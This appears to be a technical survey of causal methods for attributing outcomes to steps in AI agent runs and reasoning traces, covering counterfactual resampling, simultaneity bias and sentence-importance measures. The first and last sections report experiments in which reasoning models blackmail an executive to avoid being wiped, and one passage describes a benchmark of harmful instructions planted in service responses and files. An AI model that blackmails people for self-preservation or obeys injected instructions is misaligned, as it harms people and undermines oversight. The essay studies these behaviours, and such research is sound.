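They applied both scores to a scenario in which models can blackmail someone with private information, apparently to protect themselves. The ordinary score was fairly similar for all kinds of sentence. The stricter score was higher for sentences that planned the blackmail, and only about 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences about self-preservation, so keeping the self-preservation sentences out barely changed what the models did. This is good evidence that those sentences weren't the reason for the blackmail, though it doesn't rule out a motive the models never wrote down.

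The stricter score selects continuations by what they contain later. Traces that never return to a plan may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the score would also include the effects of those differences.

### One run or many

All the effects so far have been averages over possible continuations, which can hide large differences between runs, as the early error shows. To see these differences, we can give each run two random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep them fixed while we add or remove the error. The model performs a check when the first number is below the probability of a check, and its answer is wrong when the second is below the probability of a wrong answer.

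In half of all runs, the model checks only if the error occurs. In these runs, the error lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 60% to 30%, so it prevents a wrong answer in 15% of all runs. In the other half, whether the model checks does not depend on the error. The error then raises the probability of a wrong answer by 30 percentage points, so it causes a wrong answer in another 15% of all runs. The total effect is 0, even though the error changes whether the answer is wrong in 30% of runs.

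"Early errors don't matter on average" and "this customer got a wrong answer because of an early error" can therefore both be true. The second claim concerns a **single-run counterfactual**. If u stands for all the random draws of the recorded run, the effect is:

Y(a′, u) − Y(a, u)

Comparing one recorded run with fresh reruns confuses the two kinds of claim. Mahale illustrates this with a chain of four steps, each taking the value 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 influence nothing. Step 1 is a retrieval, and step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when the system draws each step again. Its middle column follows from the same equations but isn't in Mahale's paper.

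| Step | Fresh reruns minus the recorded outcome | Fresh reruns minus fresh reruns that keep the step | Same draws for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column of numbers, step 0 looks as important as the retrieval because rerunning the chain from step 0 also redraws the retrieval. Mahale corrects this by reusing the original random draws. The middle column shows that fresh draws also work if the investigator reruns the chain with the step unchanged as well. Comparing the two sets of reruns is enough to support a claim about the distribution of runs. Only a claim about a single run needs the original draws.

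Even with the original draws, an effect of exactly 0 doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In one run in ten, the tool call in Mahale's chain reverses the retrieval instead of copying it. In those runs, changing the retrieval moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, and the changes cancel exactly.

### Reusing the random draws of a language model

The Gumbel rule of Chatzi and colleagues makes a single-run counterfactual possible for text. The sampler picks the token v with the highest log p(v) + u(v), where p(v) is the token's probability and u(v) is its random number.

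Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Their scores are −0.31 and −0.42, so the sampler chooses A. An intervention earlier in the text then raises A's probability to 0.7. With the same random numbers, the scores become −0.16 and −0.70, and the sampler chooses A again. With fresh random numbers, B would appear 30% of the time. An investigator who saw B might conclude that the intervention had caused the switch, although the intervention made B less likely.

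*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* infers the random numbers after the run, from the recorded text. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text and can lead to different counterfactual texts, so the result is a range of possible texts for this run rather than a single one.

The larger difficulty arises when the two texts diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and generated the story again with the same random numbers. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra ends up alone while Maeve is reunited with her lost love. By then, the random number that helped choose a word in Lyra's farewell is helping to choose a word in a different scene, so it is hard to say in what sense Maeve's ending is what "the same luck" would have produced.

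Part of the problem is how a program assigns random numbers to events, which *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes for epidemic simulations. Suppose a simulated vaccine has no effect, but the program draws one random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether it works. Every later event then receives a different number than it would in a simulation without the vaccine, so infections change even though the vaccine does nothing. Averages over many simulations remain valid, but comparisons for individual people don't. The paper's remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event, such as a contact between two people on a given day. This can't help with events that occur in only one of the two simulations, such as the birth of a child whose parent would otherwise have died.

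In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They tie each random number to a turn, a line and a position within the line, so an extra word shifts the draws for at most the rest of its line. The outcomes of the original and changed runs then had a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.29 with a single random seed for the whole run and 0.02 with fresh draws. But the draws stayed aligned better for decisions with little effect, where the correlation was 0.72, than for those with the largest effects, where it was 0.21.

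Tracking an agent's random draws more carefully can't preserve the meaning of its choices. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion and option 2 now means facing it, reusing the draws favours option 2 and makes a cautious agent act recklessly. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the choice, here caution, instead of the token.

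Agent runs can diverge within a single step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes rerunning web agents without the option they had originally chosen. One step later, the original and changed runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half of their words.

A single-run counterfactual is therefore most credible for the next few decisions after a change. For an outcome many steps later, it is usually safer to estimate the effect on the distribution of runs. Shared draws can still make that estimate more precise. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) explains that they affect how the two results vary together but leave the average of each unchanged. The estimate becomes more precise if the results tend to rise and fall together, and less precise if they tend to move in opposite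 directions.

| Question | Effect | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Does this step act on the outcome apart from the later steps it led to? | Direct effect | Change the step, keep the later steps as recorded and measure the outcome |
| Would outcomes differ on average if this step had been different? | Total effect | Change the step and regenerate everything after it many times; do the same with the step unchanged |
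| Did the text in the prompt matter, given the files as they were? | Effect of what the agent is shown | Restore the same files and tools, edit only the history and let the agent continue |
| Does this idea matter wherever it appears? | Effect of keeping an idea out of the whole run | Replace the sentence and every later restatement, then compare the outcomes |
| Would this particular run have ended differently? | Single-run counterfactual | Change the step and reuse the recorded random draws, matched by event |

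## What logs alone can and cannot show

Every intervention in the table above requires running the agent again. This is often impossible because the developer has retired the model, the customer's files have changed or the agent belongs to another company. An investigator then has only logs. In a feedback loop, the investigator can get the size or even the sign of an effect wrong by comparing runs in which the agent did something often with runs in which it did so rarely.

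### Retries that seem to cause errors

In the loop of retries and errors, let a be the number of retries that each extra error prompts (0.8) and b the change in errors from each extra retry (−0.8):

- x = ay + u
- y = bx + v

A company has logged the settled values of x and y for thousands of runs. The outside influences u and v vary from run to run, independently of each other. An analyst fits a straight line that predicts errors from retries. The slope of this line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Solving the two equations together gives:

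- x = (u + av)/(1 − ab)
- y = (bu + v)/(1 − ab)

Since u and v are independent, the covariance is (b var(u) + a var(v))/(1 − ab)², and the variance of x is (var(u) + a² var(v))/(1 − ab)². Dividing one by the other leaves:

slope = (b var(u) + a var(v)) / (var(u) + a² var(v))

| Variance of u | Variance of v | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.35 |
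| 0 | 1 | +1.25 |

When the variances are equal, the analyst finds no relationship between retries and errors, even though each retry removes 0.8 of an error. If the tasks differ more in difficulty, so that the variance of v is twice as large, retries appear to add errors.

This is **simultaneity bias**. Ordinary regression assumes that the other influences on errors are unrelated to the number of retries. Here, harder tasks produce more errors, and the agent responds with more retries, so retries indicate difficulty as well as reducing errors. The slope is a weighted average of −0.8, the effect of retries on errors, and 1.25 (1/0.8), the inverse of the agent's rule for responding to errors. Two companies with identical agents could therefore get slopes of different signs just because their customers bring different tasks.

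### Why more runs don't help

The formula doesn't include the number of runs, so logging more runs doesn't correct the error. With the variances in the fourth row, 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.55, and 10,000 runs give 0.33 to 0.37. Both intervals exclude the true value of −0.8.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) distinguishes identifiability from estimability. Identifiability is whether the data could reveal an effect at all under stated assumptions, and estimability is how accurately a finite amount of data does so. This example shows that the two questions can have different answers, and more runs improve only estimability.

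Identification fails here because the loop has four unknowns (a, b and the variances of u and v), while the log provides only three numbers. If u and v are normally distributed, the variance of retries, the variance of errors and their covariance capture everything the log contains about the relationship. With equal noise, both variances in the log are 0.61 and the covariance is 0. The log would be the same if retries and errors had no influence on each other and the outside influences each had variance 0.61. It would also be the same if the loop had coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 and the outside influences each had variance 0.76.

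### Assigning the retry budget at random

The company can recover the effect if something changes retries and has no other connection with errors. Economists call this an **instrument**. For example, the company might flip a coin to give each run a high or low retry budget, where the high budget raises u by 1. Runs with the high budget then average 0.61 more retries and 0.49 fewer errors. Dividing −0.49 by 0.61 gives −0.8, the correct effect. Task difficulty is the same on average in both groups, so it doesn't bias either difference.

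Companies run randomised trials of settings like this for other reasons, so an old log may already contain an instrumental variable.

A developer who wants to know how a higher budget would affect errors needs only the budget's total effect, −0.49. Dividing that by 0.61 gives the effect of a retry itself. If retries help with some tasks more than others, the result is an average that gives most weight to the runs in which the budget changed the number of retries most.

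The company can't use the budget to learn how errors affect retries. For that, it would need something that changes errors directly, such as a bug planted in randomly chosen runs. Econometrics has two general conditions for whether data can determine an equation in a linear system. Under the **order condition**, the data can determine an equation in a system of M equations only if at least M − 1 of the system's variables are absent from it. The loop has two equations, so the condition requires one absent variable, and the budget is absent from the equation for errors.

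The order condition is necessary but not sufficient. The **rank condition** also requires the variables absent from an equation to affect the rest of the system in enough different ways. If errors depend on both retries and time spent, the company has three equations and needs two instruments. Two settings that always raise retries and time in the same proportion meet the order condition but fail the rank condition, because no log could show whether retries or time removed the errors.

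Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, told seven models to answer directly or to reason at various lengths. On 31 questions with no determinable answer, the models identified them as such in 77.1% of direct answers but only 64.4% of answers with reasoning. On control questions with known answers, reasoning lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. When Bogdan instead related accuracy to the number of steps the models actually wrote, the estimated effect changed sign. How much a model writes depends partly on how the attempt is going. Using the assigned length as an instrument for the number of steps restored the original sign.

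### How instruments fail

Assigning the instrument by coin flip guarantees that it shares no causes with the outcome, but not that it affects the outcome only through the intended step. In Bogdan's experiment, the prompt for about 15 steps also told the models to consider multiple angles, which could make a model commit to an answer for reasons unrelated to length. The comparison of prompts is still sound, but we can be less sure that the result shows the effect of one more step. In the retries example, a limit that the agent program enforces without telling the model would be a cleaner instrument than a sentence in the prompt about trying again.

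A **weak instrument**, one that barely changes the intended step, makes this problem much worse. For example, the message announcing the high budget might also make the agent slightly more careful, which directly removes 0.05 of an error. If the budget raises u by 1, the estimate is −0.89 instead of −0.8, a tolerable mistake. If it raises u by only 0.1, the same side effect gives an estimate of −2.17, because the calculation divides by a number close to 0. Even with no side effect, chance differences between the groups can be larger than such a small difference in retries.

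An intervention that depends on the outcome is not a valid instrument. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) raised the permitted number of steps for attempts that had failed, lowered it for attempts that had succeeded, and compared success rates before and after. If a model solves a task half the time by chance, about half of its failed attempts will succeed when rerun, even if the larger budget has no effect. Assigning budgets at random, or rerunning some failures with the old budget, would separate the budget's effect from chance.

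Many logs cause a different problem because they keep only the total number of retries and the errors left at the end. If the high budget raises u by 1 from the first round, the extra retries in the first three rounds are 1, 0.36 and 0.77, while errors are lower by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.62, a ratio of −0.8 in every round. Even with flawless randomisation, dividing the difference in final errors by the difference in total retries gives −0.29/1.36, or −0.21, after two rounds and about −0.04 after 20, since the total keeps growing while errors level off.

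Even a correct estimate may no longer hold after a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy can shift under another, because people adjust to the new rules. Suppose a developer updates the agent so that each error prompts only 0.4 of a retry. With equal noise, the regression slope moves from 0 to −0.34, and the effect of the high budget on errors moves from −0.49 to −0.61. The effect of a single retry stays at −0.8, which is a good reason to estimate it. But Lucas's argument applies to this effect too, because an agent that expects few retries might write its first draft more carefully, leaving only difficult errors that a retry seldom removes.

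### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers encounter simultaneity bias when they study machines that can't run without a controller, such as drones. A drone's controller changes the motor speeds in response to the drone's movements, and the engineer wants to know how the movements respond to the motors. Estimating that response while the controller is running is called closed-loop identification. The central difficulty, described in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024), is that disturbances pass through the controller and make the input correlated with the noise in the output. For the coding agent, retries are the input, errors are the output, and the agent is the controller.

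Engineers usually add a known signal of their own to the controller's commands. This outside excitation does the same job as a random retry budget. There are three families of methods:

- The **direct method** predicts the output from the input and ignores the controller. As Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, it gives the right answer for linear systems only if the engineer also has an accurate model of the noise.
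- The **indirect method** measures how the output responds to the excitation, then uses the controller's known rule to remove the effect of feedback. For the retries loop, if T is the response of −0.49, the effect of a retry is T/(1 + aT) = −0.8.
- The **joint input-output method** measures how both the input and the output respond to the excitation and divides one by the other. In the retries loop this is −0.49/0.61, the calculation with the random budget.

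The indirect method suits an agent whose retry rule is a few lines of ordinary code, because the rule is then known exactly. If a language model's output determines when the agent retries, there is no such rule to use, so the joint method is the remaining option.

Without excitation, the data may describe the controller instead of the machine. In the last row of the table of slopes, u never varies, so every run lies on the line x = 0.8y. Regressing errors on retries then gives a slope of 1.25 with a perfect fit, and the log contains no evidence of the true effect, −0.8. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) shows a less extreme case in precision machinery. The direct method gave a significantly biased result, while a method based on responses to the excitation was unbiased because the excitation was independent of the noise.

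Good control also makes the measurement harder. In the analysis by Abdalmoaty and Smith, the variance of the estimates is proportional to 1/S², where S is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. S is 0.61 in the retries loop. An agent ten times better at removing errors would have an S of 0.061, and the company would need about 100 times as many runs, or a budget change ten times as large, to estimate the effect of a retry as precisely.

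### Strong causes without correlation

An extreme case comes from Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*. The simulated controller tries to keep a value P at 0 while a random disturbance D pushes it around. P is the sum of D and the controller's output O. The controller senses only P, and changes its output at a rate of −100P. It reacts about 100 times faster than the disturbance varies. Kennaway ran it for a million time steps and computed the correlations:

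| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled value | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled value | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

The disturbance affects the output only through P, yet P is correlated with neither of them. Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from chance in these simulations. A program that infers causes from correlations would wrongly draw an arrow directly between the disturbance and the output, and would miss the three arrows that do exist.

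A coding agent that keeps a test suite passing while colleagues change a library could produce the same pattern. The agent sees only failing tests, not the library changes, and fixes each failure within minutes. In daily records, the number of failing tests stays close to 0 and seems unrelated to anything, while the agent's edits follow the colleagues' changes almost perfectly.

A longer log doesn't help, because it brings the correlation between the output and the controlled value closer to 0. The controlled value is proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a run of length T, the average product of any quantity and its rate of change is (final value² − initial value²)/2T. As long as the output stays within bounds, this average approaches 0 as T grows. Changing the controller's settings doesn't help either, because cancellation is the controller's purpose.

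Controllers also counteract experimental interventions. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat turns the heating down. An experimenter trying to set a controlled variable must either overpower the controller, which puts the system in an unusual state, or only add one more disturbance.

Some of the information survives, however. In this simulation, the change in output from one time step to the next is always −0.1 times the controlled value. An analyst who thought to compare these two quantities across the full sequence would find the controller's rule exactly. Sampling the system less often than it fluctuates would destroy this evidence.

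### What step-by-step logs repair

A log that records every step in order removes part of the simultaneity problem. In the unrolled loop, the agent chooses each round's retries after seeing the previous round's errors. If the other influences on errors are independent from round to round, those in a given round can't have affected that round's retries, which were chosen earlier. Regressing each round's errors on the same round's retries then gives a coefficient of −0.8.

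But task difficulty lasts for the whole run. A hard task caused errors in the last round, which prompted this round's retries, and it causes errors again in this round. If v is constant within each run, u is new in every round, and both have variance 1, the regression gives −0.55, which is better than the 0 from settled values but still wrong. Comparing rounds within the same run removes the effect of constant difficulty if the runs are long, but not the effect of hidden influences that change during the run, such as a colleague's edits to the same files or reasoning that the log omits.

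Longer reasoning traces tend to accompany wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) points out that harder questions could cause both, so its researchers generated 16 traces per question and compared traces of the same question. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses were less accurate even within a single problem. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that length itself does harm. The *Re²* researchers suspect that a poor start makes the rest of the response longer. To support this, they had the model continue from only the first 20% of its incorrect responses, and for most of them accuracy had already dropped significantly.

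### Steps that are both results and causes

A poor start can affect both the later steps and the answer, and the later steps may also affect the answer. Ordinary regression estimates these effects poorly, even from a perfect log.

Take an agent that first either reads the documentation or starts editing at once, with equal probability. Errors then appear in 20% of the runs in which it read the documentation and 60% of the others. Next it either rewrites the code or patches it. It rewrites in 80% of runs with errors and 20% of runs without. Compared with a patch, a rewrite lowers the probability of failure from 80% to 60% if there are errors, and from 30% to 10% if there are none. (The numbers are invented.)

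46% of runs with a rewrite fail, compared with 37% of runs with a patch. Rewriting looks harmful because the agent mostly does it when there are errors. Comparing only runs with the same error status reveals that rewriting actually lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points. But the same comparison makes reading the documentation look useless, because reading helps only by preventing errors.

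If task difficulty also influences both the errors and the outcome, the comparison is even worse for the first decision. Runs that read the documentation and still had errors were probably harder than other runs with errors. (He and colleagues make a similar objection to AI judges that read the whole transcript before blaming a step.)

James Robins, an epidemiologist, published a solution in 1986 for studies of workers exposed to hazards over many years. His **g-formula** follows the order of events. It uses the errors to account for the second decision, but lets them respond to the first:

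P(failure if the choices are c₁ and c₂) = sum over error status e of P(e | c₁) × P(failure | c₁, e, c₂)

For an agent that reads the documentation and then patches the code, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| | Then patch | Then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Start editing | 60% | 40% |
| Read the documentation | 40% | 20% |

Each decision lowers the failure rate by 20 points.

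The formula is valid if nothing outside the recorded history influences both a choice and the outcome. This assumption is often doubtful for human decisions, because a doctor or a worker knows things that nobody wrote down. It is more plausible for language models, because a model's choice depends on its prompt and the sampler's random draw, so task difficulty can affect the choice only through the text of the prompt. A log containing every prompt in full, including any hidden reasoning, would meet the condition by construction.

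Two runs almost never have the same 30,000-token prompt, so the analyst has to summarise each history, for example as "errors" or "no errors". Differences in task difficulty can then bias the comparison through details the summary leaves out. Messages about a missing comma and a corrupted database both count as "errors".

Another method weights the runs instead of summarising their history. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for a single intervention in an evolving process. Each run's weight is the inverse of the probability of the agent's choice, given the run's history. The agent had a 20% chance of rewriting the code when there were no errors, so an error-free run in which it did so counts five times. Analysts have to estimate these probabilities for human decisions, but a language model computes them as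 it writes, so the agent program could save them.

Weighting works only if every relevant choice had some chance of occurring. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, the log contains no comparable runs with a different choice. Long sequences are also a problem, because a run with 20 decisions that each had a probability of one half would get a weight of about a million. Weighting is therefore more promising for estimating the effect of one step than of a whole strategy.

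### Choices that people make

Logs are weaker evidence when a person makes the choice. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider developers who pick which coding assistant to use. A difficult repository can influence both the choice of assistant and whether its code works, so success rates in the log may reflect differences between repositories more than differences between assistants. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replaying each model on stored inputs, is enough to identify how well each model would perform. The experiment shows how good an output is for a given input, and the replays show which outputs each model would produce. The large log can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't necessary for identification and can't replace randomisation, whatever its size.

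Jin and Syrgkanis's proof covers only single responses. It assumes that the user's unrecorded state affects a model's output only through the stored input, which they acknowledge generally fails when a conversation has several rounds. A frustrated user, for example, writes different follow-up messages, and those messages also depend on what the model wrote before. Replaying a stored conversation with another model would therefore keep the user's replies to text that the new model never produced.

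The company that keeps a log mostly decides whether it contains the necessary details. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Mahale found that it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The law prescribes none for systems that assess creditworthiness. The logging duty for these systems begins in December 2027, whereas people affected by their decisions have had a right to an explanation since August 2026. Companies must keep the general description of a system for ten years but its logs for only six months. Mahale proposes also logging each step's random draws, for use in single-run counterfactuals.

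### A share that reflected the benchmark

Even without a feedback loop, complete logs can mislead if the task designers determined the pattern in the logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for agents that do office work. It contains 300 pairs of tasks, each pair consisting of a harmless version and a malicious one. In the malicious versions, harmful instructions reach the agent through channels such as an online service's response or a file on the computer.

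Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which channel leads to the most unsafe actions. Of 9,199 runs with unsafe actions, 84.9% involved instructions from service responses. This is weak evidence that agents trust online services too much, because the designers had used service responses in 225 of the 266 task pairs (84.6%) whose channel the auditors could classify. The rates of unsafe actions were nearly the same, 58% for service responses and 56% for local sources. After adjustment for risk type and attack method, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference.

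They also tried counting only the runs in which they could confirm that the agent had seen the harmful text. The order then reversed, with 58% for services and 66% for local sources. This comparison wasn't reliable either, because they could locate the moment of exposure in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. That was just below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at the outcomes, so they concluded that they couldn't answer the question from the data. Results from the harmless versions of the tasks supported their caution, since even without malicious instructions, agents failed 13.5% of the tasks built around service responses and 8.8% of those built around local sources.

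## Finding which sentences of a reasoning trace change the answer

An investigator who still has the model can run experiments instead of relying on old logs. A reasoning trace is easy to experiment on because it is only text, with no files or web pages to restore. The investigator can hide a sentence, delete it, or have the model continue from any point. Keeping the later text as recorded takes less compute than having the model generate it again.

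In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten competition math problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces average 144 sentences.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. In the correct trace, the model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which makes 20. At sentence 13, it starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. A good method should be able to find the sentence that led the model to correct its answer.

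### Hiding one sentence at a time

A language model uses earlier text through attention, in which each token draws information from the tokens before it and gives each of them a weight. Masking a sentence means setting its weights to zero for all later tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network over the finished trace and record the probabilities it gives for the next token at every position.
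2. Mask one sentence in every layer and run the network over the same text again.
3. At each later position, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities.
4. Take the logarithm, average it over the tokens of each later sentence, and repeat for every other sentence.

This gives a score for every pair of sentences. The scores approximate direct effects because the other text stays unchanged. In the binary digits trace, masking revealed a link from sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it notices that 19 and 20 disagree. Sentence 43 in turn affected sentence 65, where the model returns to the disagreement.

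Masking puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training, so Bogdan and colleagues checked the scores against those from resampling, which avoids this problem. The scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling scores also include indirect effects, but the correlation is too low for masking to replace resampling.

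Examining attention without changing anything takes even less compute. Some attention heads, called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that make plans, express doubt or check results. This pattern suggests where to look, but attention alone doesn't show that a sentence had an effect. Attention also depends on a sentence's position in the trace.

### Fitting an equation to each sentence

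The method of Wei and colleagues, called AttriCoT, deletes text instead of masking it, so it needs no access to the inside of the network. It does need the probability of every token. The investigator divides the question into pieces x₁ to x_S and the model's output, including the final answer, into pieces y₁ to y_T. Each output piece then gets its own equation:

log P(yₜ) = sum over s of αₛₜ[xₛ] + sum over τ < t of βτₜ[yτ] + γₜ + uₜ

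A square bracket equals 1 if the piece is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The coefficients α and β measure how much each earlier piece raises the log-probability of piece t, γ is a constant, and u is the error. To estimate the coefficients, the investigator deletes each piece in turn and fits the equations to the log-probabilities of the later pieces, averaged over their tokens.

The β values form a matrix with a row for each cause and a column for each piece it might affect. Everything on or below the diagonal is zero, because no sentence can affect itself or an earlier one. For a short version of the binary digits trace, the matrix might look like this (the numbers are invented):

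| | Plan | Decimal value | 19 digits | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Convert to decimal first" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "That gives 419,430" | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "So it has 19 digits" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| "The answer is 19" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan has no direct effect on the final answer here, even though the model might have answered 20 without it. We can't use (I − B)⁻¹ to combine the direct effects in this matrix into total effects, as we could for the loop of retries and errors. Each equation's input is whether a sentence is present, but its output is a sentence's probability, so the output can't serve as the input to the next equation. We also can't tell from a lower probability for "That gives 419,430" what the model would have written instead.

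The regression adds little in the standard version of AttriCoT. With one deletion per piece, there are as many unknown coefficients as distinct measurements, so each coefficient is the drop in log-probability when that piece is deleted. An optional penalty on large coefficients would change this. Regression becomes useful when the investigator also deletes pieces in pairs, which can expose two sentences that back each other up. Wei and colleagues tried adding random pairs, which doubled the computation but improved the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by less than 1%.

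The AttriCoT paper tests its method on four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and on five sets of questions. For each output piece, the test deletes up to a fifth of the earlier pieces, choosing those a method ranked highest, and measures how far the log-probability of the output piece falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. The paper reports an advantage over masking of up to 15–30% on GSM8K. Against the better of two versions of masking, its results work out to gains of 3%, 12%, 18% and 19% for the four models. On a set of logic puzzles, the two methods were almost equal, and masking was slightly ahead for one model.

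This test favours AttriCoT because it scores methods on the quantity AttriCoT measures, the log-probability of the recorded sentence, whereas the masking method measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. The results are good evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effect of deleting text from a fixed trace, but they don't show that it finds the sentences that would change the answer if the model could respond to the deletion.

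Results on the same test are a reason not to let another language model judge importance just by reading. Wei and colleagues gave an example to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, and asked it to rank the pieces. Its rankings scored 34% to 57% lower than AttriCoT's on GSM8K.

AttriCoT also showed that the question's influence, relative to that of earlier reasoning, was high at the start of a trace, then fell, and rose again between the middle and four fifths of the way through. On harder problems the second peak came later. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models return to the question to check a candidate answer, but they have not tested this.

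### Writing the rest of the trace again

An older shortcut for measuring a sentence's effect on the answer is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. If the answers before and after a sentence differ, the sentence gets a high score. When Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every position, calculations scored highest. But an earlier plan may have made a calculation predictable. The shortcut also misses sentence 13 in the binary digits trace, because an interrupted model can't carry out the conversion it just planned.

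Resampling lets the model finish. For a sentence Sᵢ, the investigator does the following:

1. Keep the trace up to the point just before Sᵢ and have the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well and have the model write the rest another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning to Sᵢ.
4. Compute the divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

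The second set for one sentence is also the first set for the next, so 100 continuations per position are enough. To compare meanings, a separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below the median, about 0.8 in this data. Without step 3, a plan that the model almost always writes would seem unimportant, because the continuations that were supposed to lack it would contain it too. But if 95 of 100 continuations begin with the same plan, the filter leaves only five for the comparison.

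By this measure, sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, including those where the model backtracks, mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. In the binary digits trace, the proportion of correct continuations declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13. The main results come from one model and ten problems that it solved only some of the time. On a problem the model always solves, no single sentence could score highly.

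The method takes a lot of computation. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations. If the trace is 4,200 tokens long and each continuation is half that length, the model generates about 30 million tokens. With masking, it processes only about 600,000 tokens and generates none.

Macar and colleagues needed fewer continuations per trace because they estimated the effects of kinds of sentence instead of individual ones. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a job in information technology. For each version of a CV, they generated 500 traces, then continued each trace once from every sentence. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but averaging over hundreds of similar sentences gives a usable estimate. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified made a rejection more likely, and remarks about skills unrelated to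 the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too.

In the same experiment, 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the model had already decided by then. An analyst with only the logs might have ranked it the most important sentence.

### Ideas that return after deletion

Resampling still underestimates the effect of sentence 13 if the model proposes the same decimal conversion at sentence 15 of the resampled trace. This kind of self-correction is the main difficulty in attributing answers to sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues didn't formally examine it.

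In their later work, Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its **resilience**:

1. Have the model write a new continuation from the sentence's position.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above the median, add one to the count and start again from that sentence's position.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

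If the decimal idea returns at sentence 15, then at sentence 22, and then not at all, its resilience is 2. High resilience means that the prompt and the earlier text keep leading the model back to the idea, not that the idea affects the answer. For example, a restatement of the question could be very resilient without affecting the answer.

Macar and colleagues measure the effect with the stricter score described earlier, which they call **counterfactual++ importance**. It counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

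The researchers applied both measures to the blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's emails. It learns from them that an executive is having an affair and will wipe it at 5pm. For each of four open reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Llama model from Nvidia and DeepSeek-R1), they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

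Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points if the probability of blackmail were about 50%. At that probability, two sets of 100 continuations would differ by about 0.01 on this measure by chance, so the sentences had no detectable effect. This result is more convincing because, under the labelling rules, plans that emphasised survival also counted as self-preservation.

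The higher score of planning sentences is less surprising, since a trace that never mentions threatening the executive can hardly end in a threat.

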